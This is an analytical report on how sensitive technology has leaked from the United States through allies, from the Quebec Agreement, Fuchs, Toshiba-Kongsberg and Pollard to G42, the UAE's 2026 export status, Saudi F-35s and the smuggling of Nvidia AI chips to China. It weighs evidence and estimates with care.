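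Britain had a serious atomic bomb project before the United States did, and shared its findings with the Americans in 1941. Once the American project had outgrown the British one, the Americans shared less with the British. President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact they signed on August 19, 1943. Each country promised not to give third parties information about the project without the other's consent. Buyers of American arms now make a similar promise, but the Quebec Agreement bound both sides and covered British discoveries as well as American ones.

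Britain already had commitments to French scientists that were hard to reconcile with this promise. Hans von Halban, a French physicist, had worked on nuclear fission in Paris with Frédéric Joliot. In June 1940 he escaped to England with the French stock of heavy water, which slows neutrons in some reactors. He and a colleague, Lew Kowarski, had claims to the Paris team's patents, and British officials made an arrangement with them to protect French interests after the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, later complained that Britain had not disclosed these obligations at Quebec.

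Halban later led the British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, which received some American information. In late 1944, a few months after the liberation of Paris, he went to see Joliot. Sir John Anderson, the British minister responsible for atomic work, approved the trip, and the American ambassador in London went along with it. Groves was furious. Joliot had joined the French Communist Party during the war, and Groves believed Halban had told him important secrets. Halban said he had discussed patents but given away no secrets. Groves kept Halban from working or leaving North America for a year.

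The agreement required mutual consent but did not specify which American official could consent for the United States. Anderson could point to the ambassador's approval, but Groves plainly did not think that was enough. The visit therefore had more to do with the two governments' disagreement about what they had promised than with betrayal.

France had better sources than one conversation. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist, had learned in Chicago and Montreal how to separate plutonium. He went home in 1946 and led the work that produced France's first plutonium in 1949.

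### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs did much more damage, and no British official approved of what he did. He was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 he joined the British atomic bomb project, and within months he was passing its secrets to Soviet military intelligence. He came to the United States in December 1943 with a team of British scientists, and from August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

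In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave a courier for Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists followed that design in their first bomb, which they tested in August 1949. A common estimate is that Fuchs saved them one or two years.

Britain's security service, MI5, had a report from 1934 in which the German consul in Bristol called Fuchs a communist. MI5 gave the report little weight, partly because the Nazi government had reason to denounce refugees. The bomb project also badly needed physicists. The Americans accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted its team and did not investigate Fuchs themselves.

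American vetting might not have stopped Fuchs. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, two Americans whom American security officers had cleared to work at Los Alamos, also gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. But there was a warning about Fuchs on file, and the United States, which stood to lose the most, never got to assess it. By relying on an ally's vetting, the United States also accepted that ally's view of how much risk was tolerable.

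Fuchs passed on papers he had written himself and information he remembered, so an inventory would not have shown anything missing. American codebreakers identified him in 1949 from wartime Soviet telegrams, about eight years after he began spying. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress restricted atomic sharing before anyone in Washington knew about Fuchs. It was debating the law in early 1946 when news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory, who had given Soviet agents small samples of uranium.

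The Atomic Energy Act created a category of "restricted data" covering the manufacture of atomic weapons and the production of the material for them. It also forbade exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The Act made no exception for Britain. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, and Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act, later said he would have written it differently if he had known of the agreement.

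The cutoff probably limited what Fuchs could pass on after he returned to England in the summer of 1946, but British scientists kept the knowledge they already had. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb independently, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The project used the knowledge of Los Alamos veterans, including Fuchs.

The two governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a much narrower arrangement in January 1948. They were discussing closer cooperation when Fuchs confessed, and the talks collapsed. Full exchanges on weapon design resumed only after a treaty in 1958. Congress had therefore reduced the risk of further leaks through Britain, but this also led to 12 years of limited cooperation and a separate British program that Congress did not control.

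### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the Soviet shipyard

During the Cold War, the United States, Japan and most NATO countries coordinated their export controls through a committee in Paris known as CoCom. The law-review article *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) called it a "gentlemen's agreement". Members agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, but each government licensed its own exporters, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored the lists. CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

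CoCom members had a commercial reason to cheat. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington first refused, then changed its mind because France was already selling similar machines. CoCom turned the American request down because France had never admitted to those sales, and Cyril Bath lost the order. According to Wrubel, Washington overlooked such evasions until the Toshiba case because it feared that pressing its allies would break up CoCom.

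The Toshiba case began with John Walker, a spy who had served on American submarines and sold naval secrets to the Soviet Union. Moscow learned from him that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. Soviet officials then looked in the West for machines that could cut quieter propellers.

In 1980 a Soviet trade organization approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine made the MBP-110, a giant milling machine that cost $4 million to $5 million. A computer could control its nine axes independently, which let it shape very complicated propeller blades. Kongsberg Trade, part of a state-owned Norwegian arms company, agreed to supply the computers. The parties signed contracts in 1981 for four machines, spare parts and five years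 of service.

CoCom's rules allowed the sale of simpler machines, so Toshiba and Kongsberg told their governments that the machines in this sale had only two axes and were going to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Toshiba's application named a model that was not in its sales brochures, but Japan's trade ministry did not question it. No Japanese official noticed that the company had shipped a different machine. At least some of the equipment went to a naval shipyard on the Baltic, near Leningrad.

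The companies needed little effort to hide the sale. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union over 18 months to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them. Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed none of this until 1985. By then Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union four more propeller machines, with five axes each.

Wrubel cites Japanese press reports that a ministry official had written Toshiba a memo on ways around the CoCom rules. Even if the reports were right, one official's help would not show that the Japanese government had decided to allow the sale.

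### How the sale came out, and what it cost the companies

Japanese officials said the sale came to light when Kazuo Kumagai, the manager of Wako's Moscow office, wrote to CoCom about it. They alleged he had first asked for money to keep quiet. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. On either account, the licensing system did not detect the sale, although CoCom's procedures included delivery certificates and end-user checks. Japan's trade ministry at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and managers at the company burned incriminating files. The public learned of the sale from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

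Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban imports from the Toshiba and Kongsberg groups. A milder law passed in 1988. For three years, it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trade and stopped the federal government from buying from their parent companies, with exceptions for some military needs. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and a Japanese court gave two of the company's employees suspended sentences.

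The machines and controllers were mainly Japanese and Norwegian technology, so the case was a breach of the allies' shared controls and should not count as a diversion of American technology. American re-export law gave Washington little power over the sale. The other CoCom members had no such law, and some thought the American one infringed their sovereignty. Congress could still punish the companies because they wanted American customers. This threat was much stronger against Toshiba, which sold thousands of products around the world, than it would have been against a small firm like Wako.

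The case also changed policy. American companies were pressing for looser controls in 1987, with support from a National Academy of Sciences report, but the Toshiba disclosure set them back, according to Multinational Monitor (1987). Nearly three years after the incident, a study published by the National Academies described Japan as committed to a far more rigorous system than it had ever had.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

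American critics of the sale said it had badly damaged the Navy's ability to hear Soviet submarines. Some put the cost of regaining the lead as high as $30 billion.

Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1970s, but the Toshiba machines were not working until about 1984, so the dates do not support the largest claims about their effect. Propellers are also only one source of a submarine's noise. Soviet designers had learned, without the help of milling machines, to mount engines and pumps so that less vibration reached the hull.

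Other companies also supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools. Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had sold it controllers for Western machine tools besides Toshiba's, including French ones, since the 1970s. The Toshiba machines probably helped Soviet shipyards make good propellers faster and more consistently, but they cannot explain improvements in submarines already at sea.

### Did Pollard's documents reach Moscow?

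Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst, spied for Israel from June 1984 until his arrest in November 1985. He received a life sentence in 1987 and was paroled in 2015. Israel first called the operation unauthorized, but admitted in 1998 that he had been its agent. According to *The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case* (Richelson, 2012), Pollard delivered about 800 documents and 1,500 intelligence summaries. Most of this was intelligence about other countries, not weapon designs, but some revealed how American surveillance systems worked.

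According to a much-repeated claim, some of these papers ended up in the Soviet Union. If so, Israel was the source of an onward transfer of material it had never officially received. Israel had made no promise about these documents, and American officials could not monitor them because they did not know Israel had them.

The claim has two main versions. In one, Israeli officials traded the papers to Moscow in return for the Soviet Union letting Jews emigrate, which would have been a decision by at least part of the Israeli government. In the other, Soviet agents inside Israel stole the papers, which would mean Israel failed to protect what it had taken.

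The earliest known source for the trade is William Casey, the CIA director. In *Why Pollard Should Never Be Released (The Traitor)*, Hersh (1999) quoted an unnamed retired CIA station chief who said Casey had mentioned the trade in December 1985. According to the station chief, Casey said the Israelis had used Pollard to get the entire American plan for attacking the Soviet Union and had traded it for emigrants. Casey had died by the time Hersh wrote, and his former colleagues could add little. Robert Gates, who became Casey's deputy in April 1986, said Casey had never told him of specific information that the material had reached Moscow. The only route Gates had heard suggested was Soviet espionage.

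*Blitzer, Territory of Lies* (1990), MERIP's review of a book about Pollard, summarized a similar account that the news agency UPI published in December 1987. A Justice Department official told UPI that investigators had traced Pollard's material to the Eastern Bloc, and a State Department source described a swap of "data-for-people". Neither was named, and no document supporting their claims has become public.

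The government was more careful in court, where Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger raised the possibility, in a secret declaration to the judge, that the material had reached the Soviet Union. An official involved told Hersh that they had wanted to prove it but "couldn't get there", so they had only suggested it. Hersh reported that the officials who suspected a trade had no hard evidence.

*The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987), a CIA damage assessment, lists the "possibility of extended compromise" of some of the material to third countries among the risks. A government appeals panel released much of the assessment in 2012, after the CIA had withheld most of its pages. The details remain secret, and the released passage doesn't mention the Soviet Union or state that such a compromise had happened.

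The assessment weakens Casey's version. Pollard said the Israelis showed no interest in American military plans, capabilities or equipment, and mainly wanted to know about Arab and Pakistani weapons and the Soviet equipment that Arab armies might receive. Lie-detector tests tended to support his account, although the CIA warned that he liked to exaggerate. He also chose much of what he stole, so he could have delivered something nobody had requested. But Israel is unlikely to have run him to obtain an American war plan if it never asked for one.

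Others have argued from what the documents contained. Hersh's sources said that some, such as those on how the Navy tracked Soviet submarines, were of practical use only to Moscow. MERIP thought a secret American handbook on radio signals would be far more valuable to the Soviet Union than to Israel. The CIA gives a simpler explanation, that Israel wanted the handbook to find out whether it could decode communications it had tapped from Soviet military advisers in Syria.

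The submarine documents are harder to explain, but they do not show that anything reached Moscow. Even if American secrets of this kind did reach the Soviets, Pollard would not be the only possible source. Walker had been selling naval secrets since 1968, and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began spying for the Soviet Union in 1985. *Did Aldrich Ames use the Pollard Spy Case to Avoid Being Caught?*, an article on a website that campaigned for Pollard, argues that officials blamed Pollard without evidence for intelligence failures in the Soviet Union. The site is partisan, but Ames's spying is a good reason to doubt any account that treats Pollard as the obvious culprit.

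There is better evidence that the Soviet Union could have stolen the papers from Israel. Israel caught at least two important Soviet spies in the 1980s: Marcus Klingberg, a senior scientist at its biological research institute, and Shabtai Kalmanovitch, who had once helped to resettle Soviet immigrants. A Soviet defector reportedly told the Americans about a third, in the Defense Ministry. Richelson notes that Soviet agents had obtained secrets through several other American allies. However, this evidence doesn't show that Moscow actually got the papers.

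The claim had not become much firmer by 2001. *Jonathan Pollard*, a briefing for Congress (Best and Mark, 2001), included it only among the arguments of those opposed to Pollard's release, who said that the information "may have left Israel" through theft or in a trade. Theft by a Soviet agent is plausible. A trade is possible, but the case for it still rests mostly on what unnamed officials said they believed.

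## Partners that also work with China: the Emirati and Saudi cases

Toshiba Machine had to deceive its own government to supply the Soviet Union, because Japan had agreed to keep such machines from the Soviets. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have not taken sides in this way, and both buy American weapons and AI chips while doing business openly with China. American forces fly from Al Dhafra Air Base in the UAE, while the Emirati and Chinese air forces held a joint exercise in Xinjiang in 2024, according to Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*.

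### How technology could reach China

A company with both American and Chinese partners can pass American technology to a Chinese customer through a sale or a joint project. The company may not know how the customer will use the technology, especially if it also has civilian uses.

Technology can also leak without anyone in the partner country deciding to share it. A Chinese supplier may build the network that carries sensitive data, and its technicians may need access to maintain it. Engineers may move from an American project to a Chinese one. American officials allege that the Chinese company Huawei has ties to China's military and that its equipment exposes customers to espionage (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). Huawei denies this.

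American officials have trouble finding out how closely partners work with China. Two former officials told Middle East Eye that the United States concluded in about 2020 that Chinese military personnel were staying at a base in Abu Dhabi. The UAE had refused an American request to enter part of the base. The refusal is weak evidence, since any country might keep foreigners out of a military site, and the former officials would not explain what else the conclusion was based on.

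### The missile software allegation

On October 25, 2025, the Financial Times reported a more specific allegation about G42, the UAE's leading AI company. The newspaper said that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that China used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

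India.com's *Big Expose* (2025) reports that the newspaper cited six people familiar with the matter. Two of them said the technology had gone to Huawei. Two said it included software to optimize the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. Such software can extend a missile's range without a new motor, for example by sending the missile higher, where the thin air slows it less.

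American officials believed the longer range would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan. But the software probably added to a lead China already had. The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025) quotes a former CIA expert on the Chinese military, who said China had spent the 2010s building missiles that overtook their American equivalents in range.

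G42 rejected the report as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent". The number of sources makes it likely that the intelligence existed, but they may all have been describing the same reports, so they are little further evidence that it was correct. Some officials treated the intelligence cautiously at the time, and they disagreed about whether G42 knew that the software would help China's military. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute that wanted tighter controls, still called G42's involvement "unconfirmed".

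It is also unclear whether any of the technology was American. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE*, a report critical of the Trump administration, calls it "U.S. technology", but its footnote cites the Financial Times article, whose headline refers to "UAE technology". Middle East Eye says the UAE may not have broken any laws. On this evidence, the case should not count as a diversion of American technology. If the software was G42's own, the case resembles the Phalcon sale, except that this time the technology had already reached China.

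As with the Phalcon, Washington applied pressure. The White House sent senior officials to tell Sheikh Tahnoon that the UAE had to choose between the United States and China for its AI industry. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo reportedly told senior Emiratis "one strike and you're out", according to The Week.

### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to assess whether G42 could be trusted with advanced American technology. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that he examined the company's leadership, security and past dealings with Chinese firms. Emirati officials also learned through him what Washington wanted G42 to change.

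In November 2023, The New York Times described American concerns about G42's links to China. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, replied that the company was trying to work with Microsoft to replace older infrastructure that included Chinese hardware (Fortune, 2023). Weeks later, G42 announced that it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times.

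Some in Congress were not convinced. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said that G42 still had "active relationships" with Huawei and other blacklisted companies, according to an AFP report published by SpaceWar. G42 answered that partnerships with Chinese companies were standard in the industry.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The deal included a binding security framework drawn up in consultation with both governments. It also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the investment because it replaced Huawei, Lim reported.

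G42 also began to give up its stakes in Chinese companies. But Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee cite a July 2024 Bloomberg report that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over G42's China fund. They see this as an attempt to hide G42's links to Beijing. Such a transfer could reduce China's influence over G42, but an Abu Dhabi firm would still hold the investments. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* urged American officials to ask how the UAE would ensure that other technology companies also separated from China.

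### Chips for G42

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a plan to let the UAE buy up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips a year. American companies would operate about 400,000 of them in the UAE, and 100,000 would go directly to G42. According to reports in October, the first export license included no chips for G42.

On November 19, less than four weeks after the Financial Times report, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42, about a third of the company's planned yearly share. It also approved chips for the Saudi AI company Humain. The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The intelligence about G42 was three years old by then, so the officials who approved the sale presumably either doubted it or thought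 G42 had changed enough.

By February 2026 G42 had also agreed to build a monitoring system for its data centers. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told Congress that the system would let American officials check whether anyone was using G42's chips in ways that broke American export rules. According to TNW, he said that G42 had, to the best of his knowledge, cut its Chinese ties.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

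The Export Administration Regulations sort countries into groups that determine which license exceptions apply. The UAE used to be in two restrictive groups, D:3 (chemical and biological concerns) and D:4 (missile technology). *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Federal Register rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, removed it from both and put it in Country Group A:5, alongside many of America's closest allies. The UAE left the missile-technology group less than nine months after the Financial Times report about missile software.

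Moving the UAE to A:5 would normally have freed the whole country from license requirements for advanced AI chips. These chips formally need a license almost everywhere, but BIS enforces this only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or a parent company in places such as China. It generally does not enforce the requirement for exports to A:5 countries. The rule keeps the requirement for the UAE but exempts particular recipients.

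The UAE's access to another license exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, is also limited to approved recipients. This exception covers some military items, satellites and dual-use goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed | Eligible |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42 | No license needed until April 6, 2027 | Not eligible |
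| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license needed | Eligible |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | License needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | Not eligible |
| Other companies | License needed unless BIS approves them | Not eligible unless BIS approves them |

The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. A chip shipment can go without a license only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. A company can apply to BIS to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

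According to the rule's explanatory section, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their approval. The binding text does not mention becoming American, but ends their approval automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that the rule also does not define an American company. G42 could therefore sell a majority of its shares and still need BIS to confirm that this was enough.

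Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new American entity. According to TNW, G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

### How open is the UAE's access?

Just Security wrote that the rule gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. That is largely right for chip purchases until April 2027. Neither needs a license, and the rule sets no limit on how many chips they can buy.

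The same is not true of the UAE as a whole. Squire Patton Boggs notes that an Emirati company that is not on the list gains nothing from the new status. BIS expects the rule to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year, although a single application can cover many chips.

Approved companies must also obey the separate rules on prohibited users and uses. G42 cannot lawfully ship its chips on to China without an American license. The next section covers chips that reach China through third countries anyway.

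A Chinese company could, however, use the chips without receiving them, by renting remote access. Just Security argues that this will now be easier, because the American limits on remote access were conditions of export licenses that G42 no longer needs. This is the critics' strongest point about the rule, which contains no condition on remote access. The monitoring that G42 agreed to in February might show Washington who was using the chips. But Helberg said its purpose was to find breaches of export rules, so it would be less useful if no rule prohibited the use.

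Besides affecting chips, the change ends restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programs. Squire Patton Boggs says Emirati government bodies also apparently became eligible to receive some hacking and network-surveillance tools under another license exception, a consequence BIS did not point out.

### The arguments for and against the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release announcing the rule, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), justified the new status by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its support in the war against Iran, and its commitment to preventing diversion. The rule adds that the UAE has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States and enforces its own export controls. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country to work with local authorities.

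Supporters of closer cooperation have long argued that shutting the UAE out would push it toward Beijing, according to The Jerusalem Post. G42's record partly supports this argument. The company gave up Chinese suppliers to get American technology, and Washington would have had much less leverage if it had never offered that technology. The argument is a weaker reason for easing the controls in July 2026, because G42 had already made most of its concessions by then. Just Security notes that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China.

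The expiry date leaves the United States some leverage, because G42 must satisfy BIS again within nine months. The Emirati government and the American companies face no such deadline, though BIS could still change the rule.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called the rule "corrupt". A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company of President Trump's family, and MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. Warren also cited reported concerns that sensitive technology could reach China. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says that nothing in the rule shows that these dealings influenced the decision. That is weak evidence that they had no influence, because a regulation would be unlikely to mention it. The motive for the rule also does not determine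 whether G42 will protect the technology.

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the UAE's new export status would make AI more secure and dismissed some of the commentary as "inaccurate", according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

### The F-35 and Saudi Arabia

In November 2025 The New York Times reported a Pentagon intelligence warning that China could acquire F-35 technology if the United States sold the fighter to Saudi Arabia. The report, relayed in *US officials raise concerns over Saudi Arabia's bid for F-35 jets* (Ward and Jackson, 2025), cited people familiar with the assessment. President Trump announced that month that he planned to make the sale.

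Three House Democrats wrote to the secretaries of defense and state on November 19, citing a Defense Intelligence Agency warning about Chinese espionage and Beijing's security partnership with Riyadh (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They noted that China had sold Saudi Arabia ballistic missiles for decades and had reportedly helped it make its own. Huawei had opened a cloud facility in Riyadh in 2023 that supported government services, and China Telecom had launched a project for Saudi government institutions in 2024.

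The letter raised the possibility that Saudi Arabia might trade F-35 technology for Chinese missiles, or that China might steal it through the networks its companies had built. Theft seems more likely, because it would not require a Saudi decision, while a deliberate trade would put American support for the Saudi fleet at risk. But the Democrats were still asking how much the Saudi defense ministry used Chinese networks, so they had not shown that F-35 data would pass through them.

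The warning is a forecast, since Saudi Arabia had no F-35s and could not yet have passed on their secrets. A forecast can still be a good reason to refuse a sale, because refusing after the technology has leaked is too late. In his first term, Trump removed Turkey, a NATO member, from the F-35 program because it had bought Russian air-defense systems. The decision did not depend on proof that Turkey had given F-35 technology to Russia.

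The United States had earlier promised F-35s to the UAE after it normalized relations with Israel in 2020. The UAE halted the deal in December 2021, after the United States imposed restrictive conditions and pressed it to reduce its ties with China, according to Air University, the US Air Force's education center. Two years later, G42 accepted a similar demand to get American AI technology. The House Democrats asked whether the administration had also required Saudi Arabia to end its military and digital cooperation with China as a condition of buying the jets.

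The State Department approved the potential sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia on September 17, 2026, according to Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). The sale covers up to 48 aircraft, according to Singsit's *US clears $24.3bn F-35 stealth fighter jets sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). The National's *Trump administration clears way for sale of F-35 fighter jets* (2026) reported the next day that the sale still needed to get through Congress. Congress does not have to vote for the sale, which can go ahead unless Congress blocks it.

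## AI chips that reach China through third countries

Middlemen in Southeast Asia have already passed on large numbers of American AI chips to China, whereas the worries about the UAE and Saudi Arabia are mostly about what might happen to American technology there. The evidence includes a guilty plea, trade records and an admission by the head of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips. This is the best-measured current case of American AI technology moving on to China, although the upper end of the leading estimate is more than five times the lower end.

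The Commerce Department has restricted sales of the most capable chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. According to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026), China cannot make enough advanced chips even for its own companies. This creates strong demand for smuggled chips. Nvidia sells many of its chips to computer makers, which build them into servers for data centers and cloud companies, so a chip can change hands lawfully several times before anyone diverts it.

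### How the schemes work

The buyer is a company in a country that the United States allows to buy the chips. It orders servers and states that it will use them itself. Once they arrive, a freight firm repacks them and ships them to China. The paperwork for the first sale looks lawful, so the seller's export staff have no obvious reason to stop it.

The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro Computer, a California maker of AI servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company to order the servers and worked with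 them on false documents naming that company as the end user. The servers often traveled from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had a logistics firm put them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that most of them went to China, because the buyer had no room to store or use so many. Prosecutors give a dollar figure for only part of those shipments, at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025.

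The group allegedly prepared thousands of nonworking dummy servers to fool the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, and later set up some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. American embassy officers also rely on serial numbers to keep track of missiles, but such checks are weak evidence if the numbers can be removed.

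Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang had not appeared in court by October. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove that Liaw took part.

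The prosecution of another defendant, named Ho, involved far fewer chips. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors in court, the scheme sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two further attempts, one to send 10 supercomputers with H100 chips and one to send 50 H200 chips. In May 2026 the government was asking the court to let it keep the 50 H200s.

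In March 2026, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with trying to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). In early October, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

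### Estimating the total

Any estimate of how many AI chips reach China through third countries has to start from the cases that came to light. The most detailed estimate is *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. A newer B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, and an A100 as about a third of one.

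Epoch AI based one estimate on evidence from outside China, counting chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the lawful supply chain. The alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro (141,000) and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (111,000), account for almost nine-tenths of that total. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but the shortfall alone does not prove it.

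The next step is to discount doubtful allegations and allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on the assumptions:

- Suppose three-quarters of the alleged Super Micro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. The total falls from 282,000 to about 191,000.
- If the allegations are 80 percent accurate overall, about 153,000 remain.
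- If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the real total is four times that, or about 610,000.

Epoch AI repeated its fuller calculation with random values for each assumption and got a median of 530,000, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate is the weakest assumption because it is based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. In the simplified version, a detection rate of 10 percent would give about 1.5 million, and 80 percent would give about 190,000.

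The other estimate uses evidence from inside China, where dealers can advertise fairly openly because selling the chips breaks no Chinese law. It multiplies the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds about a fifth for buyers who did not use a dealer. The median is 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

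Combining the two approaches gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Two earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk are somewhat lower.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
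|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for counting dealers from CNAS. The estimates also draw on many of the same news reports. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors say reached China in spring 2025 would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents at the average price in the Super Micro case. That is less than a twentieth of the estimated 660,000, and the rest depends on less specific allegations and on assumptions about what went undetected. Large-scale smuggling is very likely, but the estimated share of a third could easily be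 wrong by a factor of two.

### Traces in trade records

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a September study for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It did not estimate a total. Chinese government records also showed that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry.

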